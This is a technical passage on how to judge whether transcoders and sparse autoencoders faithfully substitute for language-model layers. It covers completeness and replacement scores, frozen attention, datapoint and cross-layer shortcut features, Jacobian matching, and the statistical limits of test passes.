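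What a test result means can depend on whether the test included error terms. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 2026) studied how language models store and retrieve facts about a user between conversations. They used per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from it. The replacement model matched the original's top token on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%) for the smallest and largest models and on 146 (97.3%) for the other two. The KL divergence was below 0.003.

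The prompts probably explain some of the distance from 50%. Each one ends partway through an answer in a fixed format, and in the second task the model has to choose between "add", "update", "delete" and "none". With so few sensible continuations, two networks can agree without being very similar.

Error terms may explain the rest. Mao and colleagues do not say whether they included error terms or froze the attention patterns in this test, but they do both in the model they use to trace circuits. If they tested that model, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and rounding could account for the few mismatches. The very low KL divergence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

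In one of the study's main findings, Mao and colleagues detected circuits in the smallest model for deciding what to do with a fact, but none for extracting facts or answering from them. Poor transcoders could produce the same result, and the researchers cite the 98.7% agreement to rule this out. That agreement rules out poor transcoders only if the test left out the error terms, because even useless transcoders would have passed with those terms included.

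### How much the features account for

Schwartz and colleagues guarded against such empty passes by counting how many functions in each rebuilt program were decompiled code. For a local replacement model, the equivalent is to measure how much of the prediction comes from features and how much from error terms.

The measurement starts from an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives the amount one node contributes directly to another. A feature's total input, before its threshold applies, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, because the CLT replaces the MLPs' nonlinear step and the attention patterns and normalising numbers are fixed. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

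Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. They then calculate two scores. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error term.

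Suppose a prediction gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.80. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, because it counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the prediction through the feature. If the path ran through three features in a row, with the same 80/20 split at each of the four steps, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would fall to 0.41.

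The researchers give both scores for an example prompt about patent examiners, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone":

| Substitute, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two substitutes account for almost the same share of each step, so the CLT probably scores much higher in the second column mainly because its paths are shorter. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the scores in the table. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

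Some prompts score far worse. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing software, with the request's spelling and capitals scrambled, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this.

Features do not dominate in image models either. After Mazur and colleagues removed minor nodes from their graphs for image features, features supplied 46% of the target's input and error terms supplied 30%. For text features, the features' share was 84%.

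Both scores count every feature as explained, even if nobody can tell what it stands for. They also describe the whole graph, which is usually too large to read. In one example, a version with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting cut it to 55 nodes, which lowered completeness to 0.70 because the removed nodes count as errors.

Despite the name, a high replacement score also doesn't mean that the substitute could run without its error terms. The pruned neurons Shabalin and Piotrowski tested beat transcoders on KL divergence in full replacement models. But attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, at the numbers of active features researchers normally use. The comparison is not exact, because the graphs apparently used the neurons without their trained correction.

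### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

Error terms show up in the graph as gaps, but holding the attention patterns fixed removes part of the computation without leaving a gap.

An attention layer determines which earlier positions to draw on, then copies information from them. The local replacement model takes the choice of positions from the recording, so its graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

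Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a language model continues with "Sally". Small transformers do this with induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", so the head attends to the "Sally" that followed the earlier "Aunt". Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the reason for the prediction.

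A comparable description of a program would record which way every branch went during one run but leave out the conditions. It might show that the function price_at returned the third price in the list, but not that the function had first compared the index with price_count.

The completeness and replacement scores don't detect the omission, because both measure influence that passes through error terms, and a fixed attention pattern is not an error term. A graph can therefore score well on a prompt even when the decisive step is missing. The full replacement model does recompute its attention patterns, but with the original weights, so its 50% agreement rate is not evidence that anyone has described how attention works.

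The gap can include more than a simple copy. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer mainly to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers searched by hand and found three features that seem to activate on the correct option in multiple-choice questions and that strongly affect the answer. They suspect that these features direct attention to the right letter.

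## Testing whether a substitute that passes works the same way

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original network only if the two reach their answers in the same way, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. Matching the final outputs, or even the output of every MLP, cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness, because different calculations can produce the same numbers. Researchers have shown this with small networks they fully understand. For real language models, they have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly from perturbation tests, in which they change an internal value in both models and compare the effects.

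### Memorising what the original computes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from a layer that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 0.5, the first neuron gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. If x is −0.5, the outputs are swapped. Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer on random lists of numbers between −1 and 1, with some set to zero. The transcoders learned the two-neuron solution without any help.

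Olah then made one list, three ones followed by zeros, account for 5% of the training data. The original layer processes this list like any other. But the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates specifically on the repeated list and writes the whole answer at once. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The features that normally handle the first three numbers shifted slightly so that they stayed off for that list.

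The sparsity penalty explains the change, because handling the three 1s separately takes three active features, while the datapoint feature handles them all with only one. The datapoint feature needs both the repetition and the penalty, and in Olah's experiments the product of the two determined whether it formed.

A simplified version shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the datapoint feature computes

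ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list it computes 3 − 2 = 1, and the outputs 1, 1, 1 are correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. It treats three unrelated numbers as one thing.

Language models probably memorise some passages, and for those a datapoint feature would be an accurate description. But a reader who sees only the transcoder cannot tell whether the network or the transcoder memorised the passage. This problem could easily arise, because web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences.

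Olah admits underestimating how much changed when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a vector contains but leaves open how the network computed it. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so it can be readable and accurate and still give a false account of that computation. An ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the network's own computation, because it has to predict the true output of a single layer after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm.

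### Matching the derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three numbers of the repeated list, the original layer and the simplified datapoint feature have these Jacobians:

```
Original layer      Datapoint feature
   1  0  0              1  1  1
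   0  1  0              1  1  1
   0  0  1              1  1  1
```

Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but on all three inputs with the datapoint feature. The derivatives therefore differ, even though the outputs at this point are identical.

Training can therefore include a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would be very expensive, since the Jacobian of one MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 entries, or nearly 600,000, for every token. Olah instead picks a random direction v and penalises

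‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

This compares how the two layers respond to one small nudge in a random direction. Averaged over many such directions, it gives the same result as comparing the full tables. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

One of the method's two known weaknesses is that a transcoder can learn features with very large weights and a strongly negative constant. These features barely activate, so they incur little penalty, but they still have large derivatives. They therefore improve the derivative score without doing any of the computation. The tanh penalty from the previous section reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features than a penalty on their total activity does.

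The other weakness is that a perfect match may be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature across ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would mostly be modelling interference. Olah therefore recommends pushing the derivatives closer together without expecting them to match exactly. He presents the note as preliminary.

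### Collapsing two steps into one

Part of the limit that Olah describes does not apply to a cross-layer transcoder. Its early features also help predict the outputs of later layers, so one nonlinear step can replace two or more. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues built a network to test whether this happens.

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew every step:

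First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Second layer: output = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The values g and h depend on c and d in the same way. When both pairs differ, e, f, g and h add up to 2, and the output is 1. Otherwise they add up to 1 or 0, and the output is 0.

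A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features activated. Eight first-layer features produced these outputs. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the statement true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four each detected that one of the pairs was equal and cancelled the values for that pair.

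The CLT had become a lookup table. It resembled a decompiled function that passes a trivial ExeBench test by returning a constant, except that the table covered every possible input. A graph made from the CLT would show the inputs determining the answer directly, bypassing the intermediate values e, f, g and h. But cutting the connection between the real network's two layers stops it from producing the right answer. When the researchers trained per-layer transcoders on the same network, the second-layer transcoder read only the four intermediate values, as the original layer does.

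The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. The penalty for a feature depends on the length of its decoder weights for all layers, joined into one vector (see the previous section). If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features that write one vector each have a total length of 2. For nine layers, the length is 3 with one feature and 9 with nine separate features. Tanh widens the gap, because the penalty for a strongly active feature is close to 1 however many layers it writes to. In CLTs that limit only the number of active features, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

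Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length separately for each layer and adding the lengths, which would remove the √2 discount. They had not tried this. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, a similar change made little difference to how active features were distributed across the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long shortcuts but still allow short ones.

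### A worked version with continuous inputs

Sixteen inputs make a very small test, but a much larger one could fail to expose the shortcut too. Let u = a − b and v = c − d, and allow each input to be any number between −1 and 1. The two-step network then computes

original = ReLU(ReLU(|u| − 1) + ReLU(|v| − 1) − 1)

A substitute could skip the intermediate values and compute

substitute = ReLU(u + v − 3) + ReLU(u − v − 3) + ReLU(−u + v − 3) + ReLU(−u − v − 3)

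For inputs in this range, u and v lie between −2 and 2. At most one of the substitute's four terms can then be positive, and their sum is |u| + |v| − 3, or zero if that is negative. The original gives the same result. If |u| and |v| are both above 1, its three subtractions also total 3. If either is 1 or less, the other contributes at most 1, and the final subtraction brings the output to zero. The two formulas therefore agree on infinitely many inputs.

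| Inputs (a, b, c, d) | Original | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1.5, −1.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with the intermediate values set to zero | 0 | 1 |

In the fourth row, two inputs are outside the range and the formulas disagree. Here u is 0 and v is 3, so the original's second term alone is large enough to produce an output of 1. The correct output is 0 because a and b are equal, and the substitute outputs 0. A researcher who relied on the substitute to explain the network would therefore miss the network's mistake.

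The last row is a perturbation test that sets e, f, g and h to zero. The original's second layer then has nothing to add up, so its output falls to 0. The substitute uses a, b, c and d directly, so it still returns 1. The test reveals the difference in mechanism on an ordinary input for which the outputs had matched.

The experimenter has to change an intermediate value and see what happens next, because only recording the values would not have been enough. The CLT in the Boolean experiment also wrote the correct values of e, f, g and h, although no later step used them. PCodeTrans pauses two programs at corresponding lines and compares their variables, and a comparison like that would find no difference.

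Researchers can also miss the shortcut if they compare only the derivatives of the final output with respect to the original inputs, because two formulas that agree throughout a range have the same derivatives inside it. The difference appears at the second layer. With inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), raising e by 0.1 raises the original's output by 0.1 but doesn't change the substitute's.

### Signs of skipped steps in real models

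Nobody can repeat the Boolean experiment on a language model, because its true circuits are unknown. Lange and colleagues instead looked for side effects of the shortcut. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. If the CLT was moving later computation into early features, its first layer should have more active features than later layers. It often had more than three times as many, whereas the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

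They also traced attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using an open cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer Gemma Scope transcoders. Every layer contributed a similar amount to the prediction with the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT.

Neither result proves unfaithfulness. A CLT is supposed to merge a chain of identical features into one early feature that writes to many layers, and this merging also shifts activity and credit towards the start. The harder problem is telling a chain that only repeats a feature from one that transforms it. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph does not show this exchange. The researchers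 acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful there if the exchange happens in the original network.

A prompt from the MIT software licence shows a more specific conflict. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders attribute this to two groups of features, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also activated outside the licence, at the expected positions in 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Moderately reversing the features made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect with an invented licence.

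Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the per-layer transcoders' verb features in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose graph looked like pure recall of a memorised text. The per-layer account has better support because the verb features also work on other prompts. But the researchers did not know the true circuit, so they could not rule out that the CLT was right about this prompt and the per-layer transcoders had added a step the original model does not perform.

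### Changing values in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness more broadly, in two ways. First, they checked whether their graphs could predict the effect of changes to the original network. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature's contribution in turn over a range of three layers and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph's ranking of the effects by size was exactly right and 0 would mean no relationship.

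This result is fairly good, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, so the test could count a success even when one feature weakened another that it should have strengthened. They also point out that direct effects between features are almost certain to appear when attention is frozen. The residual stream is a sum, so removing the vector that one feature writes lowers the activation of any feature that reads in that direction, whatever the original network uses the vector for. Indirect effects are therefore more informative, because they pass through the original network's MLPs.

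The second test compared the original with the local replacement model, which has error terms that make the two identical until they are perturbed. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way at one token position, with attention patterns frozen. Some perturbations strengthened an earlier feature, others followed the direction a feature reads, and others were random. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed run from its perturbed one, which gave a vector for each model's response.

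One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even if the lengths fit as well as possible. So most of the disagreement at that layer was probably in the direction of the responses rather than their size.

Both measures got worse with every further layer, and the sizes of the responses eventually differed enormously. Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but the direction of their responses was slightly less faithful and their errors in size were larger. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster.

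The researchers give two explanations. The first is that small differences compound, as they do when every MLP is replaced at once. The second is that the local replacement model keeps the normalising numbers from the original run, whereas the original model recalculates them. Suppose a network divides a value of 10 by 10 before passing it on. If a perturbation doubles the value to 20, the original model divides by 20 and still passes on 1, while the local replacement model still divides by 10 and passes on 2. This could explain why the sizes differ so much while the directions remain related.

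Despite the decay, perturbing the original in the researchers' case studies usually had the effects their graphs suggested, but those tests were much coarser. The team typically changed several related features together, checked whether the effect went in the expected direction, and tried different layers and chose the one with the largest effect. Such a test can confirm a broad claim, for example that features for one concept promote another, even when the graph doesn't reliably predict exact effects many layers later.

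### Comparing transcoders with the network's own neurons

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the network's own parts. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through MLP neurons, so their circuits contain no trained substitute whose mechanism might differ from the network's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two approaches, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero.

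Without further training, these pruned neurons did badly on both reconstruction and predictions. They beat transcoders on KL divergence, as described earlier, only after the researchers trained a matrix to correct the pruned layer's output. Even then, their reconstruction error was higher than the transcoders', so the researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the network's behaviour.

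However, part of the advantage may come from the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas researchers usually train transcoders only on reconstruction and sparsity. A fairer comparison would give the transcoders the same final adjustment.

Their other evidence does not depend on the correction. They compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs, as Olah had proposed, and scored each pair by cosine similarity. One transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. In late layers, pruned neurons with no correction generally did at least as well as transcoders with the same number of active units.

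Most of the transcoder's score came from features that were nearly copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the vector it reads and the vector it writes both closely match those of one neuron. In the Jacobian test, the neuron features alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Neuron features were a minority of the features in the late layers but were active much more often than the rest:

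| Transcoder for | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of feature activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Repeat training gave a similar result. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, then looked for features that appeared in both. If a feature reflects something in the network, it should usually appear again in a second training run. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, about 30 times as many, only about 22,000 recurred. That is roughly 2% of the total, and slightly more than twice the number that recurred in the smaller transcoders. Nearly half of the 22,000 were neuron features.

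The remaining features still have some meaning. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers selected the transcoder feature that best detected each pair. For 75.6% of the pairs, the text that activated this feature most strongly contained the pair. For individual neurons, the figure was 0%. Transcoders can therefore pick out concepts that single neurons do not, but it is unclear whether the network uses those concepts as separate steps.

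Experiments on arithmetic link the neuron features more directly to behaviour. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Their general comparison is weaker evidence because it relies on derivatives, which describe the response to very small changes. A transcoder with poor derivatives might still predict the effect of a large change, such as switching off a whole feature.

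The study also offers some support for the concern about CLTs. In two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski call this result preliminary. It fits the idea that cross-layer features are shortcuts, but a feature that correctly summarises several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

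### A language model with known parts

None of these comparisons has a correct answer to check against. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) supplies one by training a small language model that is already sparse. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token contribute to the output. Another language model described the neurons and used its descriptions to predict where each would activate. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network with the same loss.

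The output of each MLP is a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the middle layer with 8,192 features, eight active at a time. The transcoder had the same structure as the layer, so an exact copy was possible. They also trained a sparse autoencoder of the same size on the layer's output. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar to the neuron's, then averaged the similarities.

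| Substitute | Normalised reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder reproduced 99% of the variation in the layer's output but was far from recovering the neurons, even though nothing in this setting prevented it from doing so. A similarity of 0.709 means that a typical true vector and its closest match were about 45 degrees apart. This is far better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random vectors with the same number of dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24.

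Neurons that rarely activate probably explain much of the gap, because the reconstruction error depends mostly on neurons that are often active, while the similarity score weights all neurons equally. If so, the transcoder may have recovered the often-active neurons well and the rarely active ones badly, but an average cannot show whether it did.

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the transcoder did better than the autoencoder. It still did better when they changed the number of active features and the method of enforcing sparsity, with three training runs for each setting. They attribute this to the transcoder having to reproduce a computation, which rules out some convenient but false solutions available to an autoencoder. The results support this explanation, but they also show that low error does not rule out all such solutions. The network is tiny and its text is very simple, so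 the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

### Whether a different mechanism matters

In an online discussion of the Boolean example, a commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. By this standard, a researcher who suspects a shortcut should look for an input that exposes it, such as (1, 1, 1.5, −1.5) in the worked version. If there is no such input, the two descriptions are equally good for predicting the network's behavior, and the simpler one is easier to use.

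Lange replied that two systems could agree even on unfamiliar inputs and still contain different circuits. For example, two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A description of the first model's steps would be wrong for the second, but no multiplication problem could reveal the error.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a description of a mechanism also predicts what will happen if someone changes the network. Anyone who believed the one-step formula would expect deleting e, f, g and h to have no effect, and would be wrong for every input that makes the statement true. This matters to researchers who want to remove a dangerous ability from a model, or to know whether it calculates an answer or recalls it. If predictions about such changes count, the shortcut fails the commenter's own standard.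 The positions then differ only over mechanisms that no input or intervention could distinguish.

Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder may describe the true mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by using many separate features for something that varies continuously. This makes the network harder to understand, but what the reader learns is still true. Olah considers unfaithfulness more serious because it can lead the reader to believe something false, though he expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree.

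In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related argument about a newer kind of round trip, in which one model describes an activation vector in English and another rebuilds the vector from the description. Suppose the description includes two claims, that the vector is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the vector, the second could be false without lowering the score, because the score measures only how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.

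Šekrst and Geld regard interventions as the better test and give an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the attribution graph shows a Texas feature becoming active as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed this feature and added one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". The graph could have failed this test, because the answer came from the original network, not the substitute. But the Texas feature still belongs to the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing the network along that direction changes its answer as predicted, but not whether the network itself represents Texas as a single unit.

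## What a pass says about inputs that were not run

Perturbation tests, like the other tests described so far, cover only the inputs that someone chose to run. People who rely on decompiled code or a transcoder usually want to know about other inputs too. How much they can infer depends partly on the kind of result a test produces. A decompiler test produces a pass or fail for each input, while a splice test usually produces one average over a large body of text.

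### One verdict per input

A function with even one mismatch does not meet Tan and colleagues' definition of re-executability, so nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how often a function is wrong. If the tests catch both, a function that fails on one input in a million gets the same mark as one that fails on half of them. The pass rate also depends on the number of tests. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten random tests, but a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. The same decompiler can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks because one runs more tests per function.

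Suppose a function fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in real use. If someone draws n of those inputs at random, the chance that the function passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 26%, the function would pass ten tests only about 5% of the time. After ten passes, an analyst can therefore rule out failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out lower ones. The same calculation gives the limit for other numbers of tests:

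| Random tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Most functions that pass ten tests may be entirely correct. The incomplete SymDec search by Hu and colleagues refuted only 4.5% of those it checked.

The limits hold only if the tests are a random sample of real use. SymDec's ten tests were not such a sample. They came from ExeBench for half of the functions, and the researchers generated the rest with angr, a program-analysis tool. Passing hand-picked tests puts no limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how well the chosen inputs represent the others. Hand-picked tests can still be better than random ones at finding errors. For example, a programmer can call price_at with an index equal to price_count, a boundary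 case that a small random sample could easily miss.

For security work, even a random sample of real use may be the wrong sample, because a low failure rate in normal use doesn't protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Ordinary users might never send the enormous offset that gets past the faulty buffer check in the SymDec example, but an attacker would look for it.

The tests must also be new to whoever wrote the code. Suppose a repair model writes fifteen versions of a function, each wrong on a different random 20% of inputs. Any one version has an 11% chance of passing ten tests, but the chance that at least one passes is 82%. If the repair loop stops at the first version that passes, the ten passes are very weak evidence. To get a valid limit, someone has to choose a final version and then draw fresh tests.

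### One average for many tokens

Nearly every transcoder would fail the decompiler rule on the first token, so researchers have to choose how much error to allow. For a network with a loss of 3 nats, the 2.9% rise in loss that inneratom-ai accepted is 0.087 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the substitute is for.

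The average also conceals how the damage is spread across tokens:

| Change in loss | Mean increase |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 nats on every token | 0.01 nats |
| 10 nats on one token in a thousand, no change elsewhere | 0.01 nats |
| 10 nats on one token in a thousand, an improvement of 0.01 nats on the others | 0.00001 nats |

In the first row, the probability of each correct token falls by about 1%, which few people would notice. In the second row, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 at the affected positions, so a token's probability would drop from 90% to 0.004%. The third row includes the same failures, but small gains elsewhere make the substitute look almost perfect.

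Running more text does not make rare failures visible in the mean loss. McDougall and colleagues measured loss for their sparse autoencoders on about 2.1 million tokens. If a substitute added 10 nats of loss to one token in a million, that sample would probably include about two such failures, which would raise the mean by only 0.00001 nats. A decompiler that gave two wrong outputs in two million tests would fail. Splice tests typically cover far more inputs than decompiler tests do, but researchers leave out much of the information when they publish only the mean.

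Reconstruction error can hide a failure in a similar way when one direction dominates the vectors. If a share w of the variance lies along that direction and the substitute reproduces it almost perfectly, then

error in the other directions = total error / (1 − w)

In this formula, from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, both errors are fractions of variance unexplained. If w is 95%, a total error of 1% means a 20% error in everything else.

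Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at the worst cases, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested three circuits, small sets of network components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for a task. In indirect object identification (IOI), the network is given a text in which Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a snack to someone, and it should complete the text with "Mary". The "greater-than" task is to complete a range of years with a later year, and the "docstring" task is to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

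To test a circuit, they ran its components on one prompt and gave the rest of the network values from another. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full network's. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs.

| Task | Mean KL divergence | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
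| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The means are already high, perhaps partly because the researchers paired prompts more freely than the original studies had. The worst cases for IOI often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, a pattern that could not be seen in the means. This suggests that components outside the circuit help process those sentences. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answer matched the full network's.

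The earlier calculation for decompiler tests also applies to worst cases. If a researcher measures the KL divergence on 59 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that no more than 5% of all such prompts would exceed the largest of the 59 values. One extreme prompt can make this limit very loose. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes 1,282 prompts to get a tighter limit by using the sample's 96th percentile instead of its maximum. They warn that their million pairs should count as only about 1,000 independent samples, because each prompt appears in many pairs.

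Top-1 agreement is a yes-or-no result for each prompt, so it can support a similar limit. Mao and colleagues found agreement on 148 of 150 prompts for their smallest model. If those prompts were a random sample of the model's memory tasks, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 4%.

A good average on general text can also hide a loss on one task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared standard autoencoders with a new design meant to preserve the information that simple models can read from a layer. The new design would pass if its KL divergence was no more than 1% above the standard design's, a threshold set in advance. All three versions passed on 2,048 samples of web text, with KL divergences 1% to 3% lower than the standard autoencoders'. But on 2,048 IOI prompts, GPT-2 was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate with the new design in place. The web-text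 result would therefore have led someone studying that task to choose the wrong autoencoder.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Statistical limits don't apply to kinds of input absent from the sample. Unless they state otherwise, McDougall and colleagues test their autoencoders and transcoders on the same kind of text they used for training. This measures ordinary performance fairly, but a trained substitute is likely to do best on that kind of text.

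Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could behave quite differently from the network on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching the output of every MLP, not just the final prediction. Their scrambled request for password-stealing software shows that the risk remains. The graph for that prompt consisted mostly of error terms, even though a test comparing the local replacement model's output with the network's would have found a perfect match.

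That one prompt was chosen to illustrate a limitation, so it does not show how quickly transcoders get worse as text becomes more unusual. Experiments with other kinds of substitute give a better idea of the pattern.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. One attention layer finds the bracket to close by comparing vectors. The researchers simplified the network by compressing these vectors to a few dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified network nearly always matched the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often differed from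 it. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original had learned the general rule.

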